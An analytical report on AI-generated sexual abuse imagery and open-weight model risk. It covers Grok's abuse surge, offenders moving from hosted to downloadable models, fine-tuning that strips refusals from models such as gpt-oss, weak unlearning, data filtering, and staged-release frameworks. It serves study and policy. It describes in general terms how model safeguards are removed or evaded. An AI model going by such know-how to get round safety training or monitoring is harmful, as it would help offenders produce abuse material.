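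DALL-E 2, another hosted image generator, had a very different record. OpenAI released it in April 2022 after filtering sexual images out of its training data. OpenAI also filtered prompts and outputs, required users to register, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. The availability of Stable Diffusion from August 2022 weakens this as evidence that the safeguards worked, because anyone who wanted such images could use it instead. Even so, OpenAI had much the same power over its model as xAI had over its own, and OpenAI used that power before the harm appeared.

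### What regulators and courts have done

Eleven months after the surge, the main investigations had not produced final decisions. In October 2026 Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken its duties to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It had also found that some users who hadn't verified their age could reach pornography on X. After X changed its systems to prevent this, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Vergnolle describes the European Commission's case as unresolved in December and argues that existing law was adequate if regulators enforced it. Canada's privacy commissioner, however, concluded in June that Grok's image tools had violated Canadian privacy law.

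On 23 November two Democratic state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, arguing that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Their case concerns decisions made before release, so a prompt response in January would not have fully answered it. A proposed class action makes the graver claim that xAI reused Grok's abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, the company's control over the model made the harm worse, since each update could have carried the abuse into the next version.

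xAI has meanwhile tried to place responsibility on a user. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of generating CSAM with Grok, its first such case, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported. Musk had said in January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. One lawsuit in six months is a small number beside CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images. But it does demonstrate that using a hosted model can end with the user's name in a court file.

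### Offenders who avoid hosted services

The Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 report describes offenders advising one another not to make CSAM with hosted models such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. They give this advice on dark web forums, which are reachable only with software that hides a visitor's identity. Some forums ban members who try to do so. The offenders worry about surveillance, how long companies keep data, and the chance that the activity could be linked to a person. The foundation concludes that hosted models have little appeal for this community, which puts anonymity and control first.

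These conversations are some of the best evidence that monitoring deters anyone, because the participants were talking among themselves and had no reason to flatter xAI. Their fear also doesn't depend on how good the company's detection is. Grok's safeguards were notoriously weak that winter, but a record of a request can incriminate someone even when the safeguards fail to block it.

Yet the same foundation had found offenders using Grok a few months earlier. In January 2026, members of a dark web forum boasted of using Grok Imagine to make sexualized and topless images of girls, according to The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The foundation's analysts confirmed finding criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from the tool.

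The two findings are compatible. The warnings came from particular forums, which would have little need to ban something that none of their members did. Offenders also differ in caution and skill, and some may have thought their images would probably go unnoticed on a service producing thousands of sexualized images an hour. Together, the warnings and the January images show that monitoring deters some experienced offenders but not all of them.

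### Prevention or displacement

The forum members who give these warnings are probably mostly switching tools rather than stopping. The foundation reports that offenders still prefer downloadable models, so a person who follows the forum's advice makes the same material and becomes harder to catch.

Monitoring can stop most would-be offenders but prevent only a small share of the images, because the people who would make the most images may also be the most likely to switch to another tool. Suppose fear of being traced keeps 1,000 people off a hosted service. One hundred are experienced offenders who would each make 50 images, and 95% of them switch to a downloadable model. The other 900 are opportunists who would each make one image, and only 20% of them find another tool. Monitoring has then stopped 725 of the 1,000 people but prevented only 970 of the 5,900 images, or about 16%.

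The numbers are invented, but they show why the answer depends on whether one counts people or images. Counting images also treats them all as equally harmful. An opportunist's single picture may show a classmate and spread around a school, so preventing it can matter a great deal to that child.

The Grok surge suggests that there were many opportunists. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexualized deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour while Grok was producing 6,700. Even if each site averaged 79, Grok made 17 times as many as all five together. Most of its users apparently had not sought out those sites before, and probably would not have set up their own model. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or place inside a large platform.

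The comparison leaves out private tools, which produce no public posts to count. A better test would be to track other services after the January restrictions. If the five sites averaged 79 images an hour between them and had absorbed a tenth of Grok's 6,700, their output would have risen to more than nine times its previous level, which would be easy to detect. Researchers would also need to check Grok's own app, the nearest substitute and the one xAI could most easily have closed.

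Moving elsewhere also takes effort, which deters some people. Kamachee and colleagues argue that added friction meaningfully reduces this kind of abuse even when it cannot prevent all of it. The fall in Grok's output after xAI imposed a modest fee is consistent with this. Their argument is much less reassuring about the forum members, who have already made the effort.

### What the American report counts include

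Reports to NCMEC are an imperfect measure of the problem. Those involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, about 14 times as many. Kamachee and colleagues note that they include other kinds of child sexual exploitation besides AI CSAM, such as guides to grooming children and apps that undress people in photographs. The 67,000 is therefore not a count of images or offenders.

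As with companies' own totals, a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that people are making more material. One possible cause is that developers are checking their training data against lists of known abuse images and finding many matches to report. Developers train image models on collections of pictures from the web, and some of these collections contain photographs of real abuse. Researchers found such material in LAION-5B, the collection used to train the early Stable Diffusion models.

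Removing those photographs helps the children in them and makes the model safer. But the reports would concern old photographs, not images made by a model. If one company reported 200,000 matches separately and NCMEC classed them all as AI-related, a total of 67,000 would rise to 267,000 even if nobody had generated a new image. NCMEC would have to count reports about training data separately from reports about users to show whether AI-generated CSAM is increasing.

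Displacement could also lower the number of reports to NCMEC without reducing the amount of abuse material. Once an offender has moved from a hosted service to a downloaded model, NCMEC may learn of the images only if the offender later uploads them to a service that checks for them.

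## Child sexual abuse material made with downloadable models

Many of the downloadable models that offenders use to make still images descend from Stable Diffusion 1, which the British company Stability AI published in August 2022. Like DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, it could turn a written description into a convincing photograph. Older tools did this badly or required skill. OpenAI kept its model on its own servers, but Stability AI let anyone download the weights.

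### Two image generators of 2022

Kamachee and colleagues treat the pair as the main precedent for how a company's choices at release affect later abuse. The table lists the differences they describe.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of release | Hosted | Open weights |
| Users | People who registered and stated their purpose | Anyone |
| Training images | Web images, with sexual ones filtered out | Web images with little filtering, including sexual ones and some CSAM |
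| Output filter | On OpenAI's servers | On the user's computer, where the user could switch it off |
| Rules of use | OpenAI could suspend accounts | A licence that nobody could enforce in practice |
| Tests before release | Internal tests, and outsiders trying to cause harm | A trial with users, but no reported tests for NCII |
| Later changes | Reached every user | Reached only users who wanted them |

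People first misused Stable Diffusion mainly to make sexual images of celebrities. Within months, volunteers had built tools that could teach the model a private person's face from a few photographs, and simple interfaces for people with no technical skill. Dozens of "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a sexual one, grew out of this work. The research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 services offering synthetic non-consensual intimate images in September 2023. Most of the victims were women and girls. Some of these services may not have used Stable Diffusion, but no comparable trade grew up around DALL-E 2.

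Post-release control alone can't be credited with the difference, because the two models differ in every row of the table. DALL-E 2 was trained on few sexual images, so it might have been a poor tool for making them even if OpenAI had published its weights. Isolating the effect of control would take two more models: a hosted one trained on the same images as Stable Diffusion 1, and an open one trained on filtered images. A later version of Stable Diffusion is close to the second, and people used it far less for sexual content, which suggests that training data accounts for a good part of the gap. Grok's record shows that hosting a model does not prevent abuse if the owner is slow to act.

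The history of the two filters is better evidence about control because it doesn't depend on the training data. Researchers bypassed both, but only OpenAI could fix its filter for every user.

### How offenders took up open models

Hobbyists improved open models until they could make more realistic adult pornography, and offenders then used the same models and techniques to make CSAM, according to *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) reports that child-safety researchers began to detect highly realistic examples in early 2023, only months after the release of Stable Diffusion. There was also some evidence that offenders had retrained models on photographs of known victims.

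Such images were still a small part of what offenders shared. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, worked on the 2023 study and later updated its figures. Its *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) reports that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities in June 2023. The share later stayed around 1%, but the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

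If the communities shared twice as many files in total, a steady 1% share would mean twice as many AI images. The sample also leaves out images that people made and kept to themselves, and images that teenagers made of classmates and passed around a school.

In late 2024, the most popular tools in these communities were still descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an October 2022 model that hobbyists had trained further on adult sexual images. Pfefferkorn had noted earlier that people kept using the first models after official versions with more controls were released. Two years is a long time in this field, but offenders have little reason to replace a tool that already works, so dangerous models can't be counted on to fall out of use as they age.

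### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the list included links to known CSAM. The researchers checked the linked images by hash matching through a Microsoft service, so they never had to look at them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked matches, and Thiel then searched the list for images similar to the confirmed ones.

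The study found 3,226 suspected cases and validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Both figures are probably too low for the period when developers were training on the list. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead. If dead links had led to abuse images as often as live ones did, the 1,008 validated cases would imply about 1,440 originally. Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what the study found.

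LAION (2024) rejects the higher estimates. It compared the list with 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links and found 2,236 matches, which it calls an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. The true number could still be larger, because the comparison covered only material that child-protection groups had already catalogued and used exact hashes, which miss altered copies.

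Even 10,000 such images would be fewer than two in every million. Each one is a further violation of the children in it. Their effect on what the model can do is harder to judge. Thorn explains that a model can learn to produce CSAM from abuse images, or by combining what it has learned from innocent pictures of children and from adult pornography. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been trained on all three kinds of image, so removing every abuse image from the list beforehand might not have made the model safe.

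LAION took the list offline in December 2023 and published a cleaned version the following August. This did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers. Each training image slightly adjusts the model's weights, and the finished model runs without the images. Deleting a link therefore affects only models trained on the list afterwards. Thiel compared a finished model to a snapshot of its training at one moment.

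Correcting Stable Diffusion itself would have meant training a new model, or trying to remove what the old one had learned, and then persuading everyone with a copy to switch. Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of other models on version 1.5, each of which would have needed the same correction. When the clean list appeared, Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. One well-known copy had just disappeared from Hugging Face, but others remained elsewhere.

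LAION couldn't recall the list either, because laboratories had their own copies. It could only urge them to switch to the new version. Publishing a corrected list also carried a risk, because anyone who compared the two versions could have seen which links led to abuse material. To hide those links, LAION deleted tens of millions of others at the same time.

### What the 2025 figures show

The Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-made abuse videos rose steeply in 2025, but its total for images and videos combined rose much less. The foundation assessed 15,036 images and videos over 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 were from 2025, leaving 7,007 from 2024.

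| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | up 15% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | down 34% |

The foundation's analysts said that people making this material may have moved from still images to video as open video models became available. The table fits that explanation, although the foundation does not record such switches. The fall in still images did not last. The foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

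Of the 2025 AI videos, 65% were in Category A, the most serious of the three categories in British law. The Internet Watch Foundation put 43% of the criminal videos made without AI in the same category. People making a video with AI can choose what it shows without access to a child, which might explain part of the difference.

One discovery can change these totals substantially. The average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections could create an apparent surge or hide a real one. Analysts also cannot see material on private computers or in encrypted exchanges, and the foundation believes it sees only part of what exists.

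As models improve, their greater realism can also lower the number of images recorded as AI-generated. Analysts can sometimes recognize an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. If they do not know the child, they may record the image as a real photograph.

These figures don't show which model made each image. The foundation instead bases its view that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" on what its analysts see offenders discuss and exchange. On one dark web forum in December 2025, they found 202 models on offer, some able to reproduce the likeness of known victims. This is good evidence about organized offenders who share tools, but much weaker evidence about a teenager with a nudify app, who may not know what kind of model the app uses.

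### Why a local copy escapes every control

A person running a model at home needs no account, leaves no log with the developer and can ignore every update. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) states that no central authority can restrict a model's use after someone has downloaded it.

Add-on files make the problem worse. They adjust a model that the user already has, for example to reproduce one person's face, and people can make them on an ordinary home computer. The files are small enough for offenders to share privately, and saved copies keep working offline after a website deletes the original.

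Add-ons can also make a model more harmful after its release. Other people have been extending Stable Diffusion 1 ever since Stability AI published it. A test of the original model in August 2022 could not have covered an add-on that somebody made three years later from photographs of a child.

Running models locally may also weaken deterrence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply "lawless space theory", which holds that people are more likely to offend online where they expect anonymity and little enforcement. The theory predicts that some people who would never type an illegal request into a company's website will try one with a model on their own computer. Nobody has measured how many do, but the theory would explain why offenders who warn one another against hosted tools mention traceability.

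Police can still catch people who run a model locally. In early 2025, they made dozens of arrests in an international case involving a group with hundreds of members that was dedicated to AI CSAM. Investigators can trace payments and messages and search seized computers. But these investigations usually begin when an offender deals with somebody else, so a person who makes images and never shares them leaves the police very little to find.

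### The pattern repeats with video

In 2025 several developers published the weights of capable video models, and the foundation's analysts saw offenders start using them almost immediately. Within a year, the videos offenders made went from simple clips to longer films with several scenes and, more recently, sound. In October 2025, Ó Ciardha and colleagues still considered video tools relatively immature and called for prevention efforts to prioritize making them harder to misuse.

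Kamachee and colleagues examined ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month. They searched online communities and model-sharing sites, and compared each family's share of sexual material with its share of ordinary material. A few families accounted for most of the sexual material, much as a few image models had after 2022. The measure is indirect, because most sexual content is not CSAM and search results don't show how many people use a model. The researchers assume that sexual use in general is informative about abusive use.

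The researchers also looked for any mention of precautions against NCII. The most common was a ban in the licence, which five of the ten licences included. Two developers said they had filtered sexual material out of the training data, one only in an email. None reported a staged release, which would have let the company watch how people used the model before giving up control. Some may have done more than they reported, but only one replied to the researchers' questions. Stability AI's experience with its own licence was by then three years old, so these developers had less excuse for relying on one.

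### What restricting the next model can achieve

Developers can no longer restrict access to models already in circulation, or update, monitor or withdraw them. They can still decide how to release the next one, but it is unclear how much restricting it would help while the old models keep working. Sceptics argue that one company's precautions achieve little if another has already released a model without them, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

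The argument is strong when a new model offers offenders nothing they lack, as with a still-image generator that is no more realistic or easier to use than existing ones, but it is much weaker when the model can do more. Abuse increased greatly after Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, even though people had been faking sexual images with photo-editing software for years and with face-swapping programs since about 2017, because the new tools needed far less skill and gave better results. The same thing happened with video in 2025, when offenders already had good models for still images.

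Suppose 1,000 people use old models, and each does one unit of harm a year. A new open model would double the harm each of them does and attract 500 more people, who would each do two units a year. Total harm would rise from 1,000 units a year to 3,000. Restricting the new model perfectly would prevent the additional 2,000 units a year but not the original 1,000. If another company published an equivalent model after six months, the restriction would prevent 1,000 units in total. If the new model were no better than the old ones and attracted no new users, restricting it would prevent no harm.

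Kamachee and colleagues reply mainly with their argument about friction. They support it with research on digital piracy, which found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. People could still find free copies with some effort, but many didn't bother.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who gives up looking for a pirated film can buy a legal copy, but someone looking for CSAM has no lawful alternative and may keep searching. The piracy research also concerns making existing copies harder to find rather than withholding a new model. That research gives little reason to think that obstacles will stop the organized offenders the foundation monitors, who already have their tools and help one another use them.

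Friction is more likely to work against teenagers, who are a substantial share of the people making sexual fakes. In a survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. The foundation also helps run a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) reports that, by the time the foundation published its half-year figures for 2026, the service had received 420 reports of apparently faked or altered images, compared with 397 in all of 2025. A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to spend a weekend learning to run a model. He will use an app if he can find one, and app makers need a model that is cheap, capable and free of effective safeguards.

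Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases shape what comes later. Volunteers build interfaces, guides and add-ons around the first capable model they can download, and these remain after the developer has lost interest in the model. Restricting access therefore does the most good for the first model with a new ability, and less for each equivalent model that follows. Its effect also depends on other developers, since a single unprotected release can supply the app makers. Kamachee and colleagues want developers to make model weights harder to misuse before publishing them. They do not want to prohibit powerful open models, which they value for research and for spreading power more widely.

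## Safeguards built into weights that cannot be recalled

Protecting an open-weight model against misuse is more demanding than protecting a hosted one. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a business day of learning about its flaws, but the developer of an open-weight model has to finish the safeguards before release, because later repairs reach only the people who choose to install them.

The safeguard must also survive attempts to remove it by anyone who has a copy of the model. They can try as often as they like, because the developer has no account to suspend, and they need to succeed only once. If they publish the altered version, everyone else can download it. If 1,000 skilled people try to remove a safeguard and each has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan,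 Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since the model's release in August 2025.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make removal difficult. Researchers call this difficulty tamper resistance and usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

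### What each safeguard leaves in the weights

How hard it is to remove a safeguard depends largely on how much of the underlying capability the model retains. Refusal training, for example, teaches a model to decline requests it could still fulfil. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with safeguards and what they can do without them.

| Safeguard | What stays in the weights | Effort needed to undo it |
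|---|---|---|
| Filter beside the model | The whole ability | Almost none |
| Trained refusal | The whole ability, plus a habit of declining | Low, and none for someone who downloads an altered copy |
| Unlearning (training a finished model to lose an ability) | Often much of the knowledge, in a form that is harder to reach | As few as ten training examples for some leading methods |
| Tamper-resistant training (training a model to resist later changes) | Often much of the knowledge, with more resistance to recovery | Several hundred steps in the best outside tests |
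| Removing harmful training data | Little of the targeted knowledge, if the filter works | More than 10,000 steps in one study of biology |

Step counts are a rough guide because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The inventors of a defence also tend to report more resistance than outsiders find when they attack it.

Unlearning has been disappointing so far. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Training on just ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject broke some leading methods, so a hospital adapting a model to its own records might restore the knowledge by accident. Results for image models are somewhat better. Kamachee and colleagues describe a method that resisted 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images while leaving the model able to learn harmless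 ones.

A newer approach separates selected abilities into modules during training, so that the developer can leave a module out of the published weights. If this worked well, a company could publish a general model and keep its dangerous biology module on its own servers for vetted users. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

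Stability AI unintentionally provided a comparison of filtered and unfiltered training data. It trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on web images that included pornography, then filtered adult images out of the data for 2.x. After users complained, it appears to have included them again in the training data for the next version, SDXL, although the SDXL technical report gives no details.

Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions and add-ons for each generation on Civitai, a distribution platform. The last column is calculated from their counts and ratios.

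| Version | First released | Adult images filtered out? | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per 100 others | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | No | 37,075 | 49 | about 75,700 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Yes | 186 | 20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 | about 27,600 |

Version 2.x has 186 sexual models, about 200 times fewer than 1.x, but it also has about 80 times fewer models of other kinds. If it had as many other models as 1.x and kept its ratio of 20 sexual models for every 100 others, it would have about 15,000 sexual models, still 59% fewer than 1.x. Most of the fall to 186 comes from people hardly using 2.x for anything.

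The filter may explain much of that unpopularity. One user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make sexual images. Others complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, which suggests filtering pornography wasn't the only change that mattered. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes to the model's design and its users' habits may have contributed.

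The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because 1.x remained available. Anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using it or, from July 2023, move to SDXL. Few people had a reason to retrain 2.x, so the figure of 186 is weak evidence of how hard retraining would have been. Users' return to less filtered models does show that they noticed the filter's effect, and that a developer that filters its data can lose users to its own older model.

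A developer's announcement that it has filtered its data is weak evidence by itself. The makers of one video model reported that they had filtered sexual content from all their training data, yet the model became popular for making sexual videos. They mentioned the filtering in a single sentence and gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was poor or users retrained the model afterwards.

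Preventing an image model from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends as much on what developers filter from the training data as on how well they filter it. A model trained without known abuse images can still produce CSAM by combining what it learned from adult pornography and innocent pictures of children, so filtering out the pornography as well can help.

### Filtering out biological knowledge

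The best controlled evidence on data filtering comes from language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different versions of the same text. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded all of them, which removed 8.4% of the main collection. In a milder version, a second program examined the flagged documents used in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

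The researchers tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model could not compare the choices. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

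The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

This is a large improvement on a low starting point. The whole attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a determined person could rent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that finding suitable text would be harder than paying for the computing, because their collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether this is a meaningful obstacle. Finding material would be much less of an obstacle for sexual images, since the web is full of adult pornography.

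A filtered model can still use dangerous information it never learned if somebody gives it a document containing the answer. People who already have the right document need less help, although a model might still explain it to them. One safeguard added after training prevented this use, so such safeguards can complement filtering. None of the combinations withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

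The models were small and far less capable than leading ones, and the tests measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out a project. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as a laboratory technique, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language, which don't depend on rare facts.

A weak filter may achieve very little, because a model can still learn a fact from fewer accounts of it. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found that the two performed similarly in biology.

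Stephen Casper is a lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, of the paper on open technical problems, and of the Stable Diffusion comparison, so these sources are less independent than they may appear. OpenAI's discouraging result is a useful check because it comes from a separate group.

### Reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied the idea to a model near the frontier. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement between models from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

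The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. That matters to an attacker who gets only one chance, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. But someone who could try twice would succeed 96% of the time if the attempts were independent.

Hacking knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge than the biology studied in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and a model that can find and repair software faults has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Casper and colleagues call this overlap an open problem for data filtering.

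The timing of the removal may also have limited its effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and says most of the differences come from later training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the base would have kept any information about attacks from its earlier training.

Moonshot still deserves some credit for giving up part of a capability it could have advertised and for publishing the size of the reduction. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that more autonomous AI will accelerate hacking. But even with its hacking ability reduced, a new model may still be much more dangerous than the one it replaces.

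### Testing the worst version of a model

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after other people modify it. Ordinary safety tests cannot establish this because they measure the model as released. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats only because it refused to answer.

OpenAI therefore tested versions that it had deliberately made more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who had technical expertise, good training facilities, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no requests, which did not reduce its abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

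In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and beat it by one point on the other. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run further tests, on which the altered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. On most of OpenAI's own tests, an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss.

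The extra training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The altered model failed every attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what open models could do, and it released the weights.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities but did not do the same with the rival open models in the comparison, so the rivals' scores understate what an adversary could get from them. Publishing gpt-oss therefore probably added less risk than the scores suggest.

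However, judging releases only by marginal risk can let small increases add up. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to three points above the best open model, each release would look minor, but ten in a row could raise the level by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend considering total risk as well. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its model against a changing baseline and without external oversight. Outside groups gave OpenAI feedback, but the company alone made the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

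### What a test before release cannot foresee

OpenAI's testers used the tools available in mid-2025, but the weights they approved will also work with tools that people build later. The altered model failed at hacking mostly because it managed time badly, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking. Better software around the model might correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple software and fairly small sets of training data, so they may have underestimated what an adversary could achieve even with the tools of the time.

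A technique for teaching Stable Diffusion 1 a particular person's appearance came out only a month after the model did.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers specify the adversary before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. They would describe the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. This would expose unrealistic assumptions, such as an attacker who gives up after a week, and make tests by different companies easier to compare. Developers cannot use the profile to predict what the same attacker will be able to buy in two years.

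David Krueger, a professor of machine learning quoted in the paper, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A test that finds danger is therefore a good reason to withhold the weights, but one that finds none supports publishing them only while the test's assumptions hold. When a new tool appears, the developer of a hosted model can repeat the test and change the model if necessary, whereas repeating the test on an open model can only inform the next release.

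### What a hosted period can teach

Staged release reduces this problem by postponing the irreversible step. The developer first hosts the model, watches how people use it and repairs what it can, then publishes the weights, after which it can no longer do either. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, as Tse and colleagues describe. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so the planned hosted period was at most twelve days.

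Twelve days is enough to notice common problems but not rare ones. If users would come across a flaw once every 90 days on average, the chance that it appears at least once during a hosted period of t days is 1 − e^(−t/90).

| Hosted period | Chance that the flaw appears |
|---|---|
| 12 days | 12% |
| 90 days | 63% |
| 180 days | 86% |

Even then, the developer has to recognize the flaw when it appears. The users it sees will also be unrepresentative, because the experienced offenders who warn one another against hosted services will probably stay away, and any attacker who knows the publication date can wait until then.

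Most people who use a hosted model cannot alter it, although altered versions cause much of the harm after the weights are published. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could offer fine-tuning while the model is still hosted. They note that these developers would usually not want to restrict the training data, because they are trying to find out what people would do with the weights. This exposes the public to some risk, but for a limited time and while the developer can still shut the service down.

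Repairs made during the hosted period must also work in the published model. A host can add an output filter the same day it learns of a flaw, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. The developer has to change the weights and test them again, which may take longer than the hosted period allows. A fixed publication date therefore undermines staged release. A developer would do better to publish once it has gone a certain time without finding a serious new flaw.

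Delaying the release of weights also holds up researchers who need them and may let a rival publish first. In the summer of 2026, leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so a model that spent six months as a hosted service might be almost obsolete when its weights came out.

### What the 2026 proposals ask of developers

Tse and colleagues' framework, written for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, turns these ideas into a procedure. It sorts models into three zones by risk, including the risk from altered versions that others might make.

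| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after harmful fine-tuning | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, host the model or limit the weights to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess the model |

A developer rates a model by weighing what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model rated green when hospitals and power companies have good defences could be rated yellow when they don't. The developer should set a lower danger threshold for an open model than for a hosted one, because the developer can't rely on later controls to reduce an open model's risk.

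Tse and colleagues consider testing under harmful fine-tuning necessary, and want auditors to have full access to the weights. They say developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they materially change the training data, the methods or the tools a model can use. Models that surpass the most capable closed models would need the most demanding tests and an outside audit, while those well below that level would need only simple tests.

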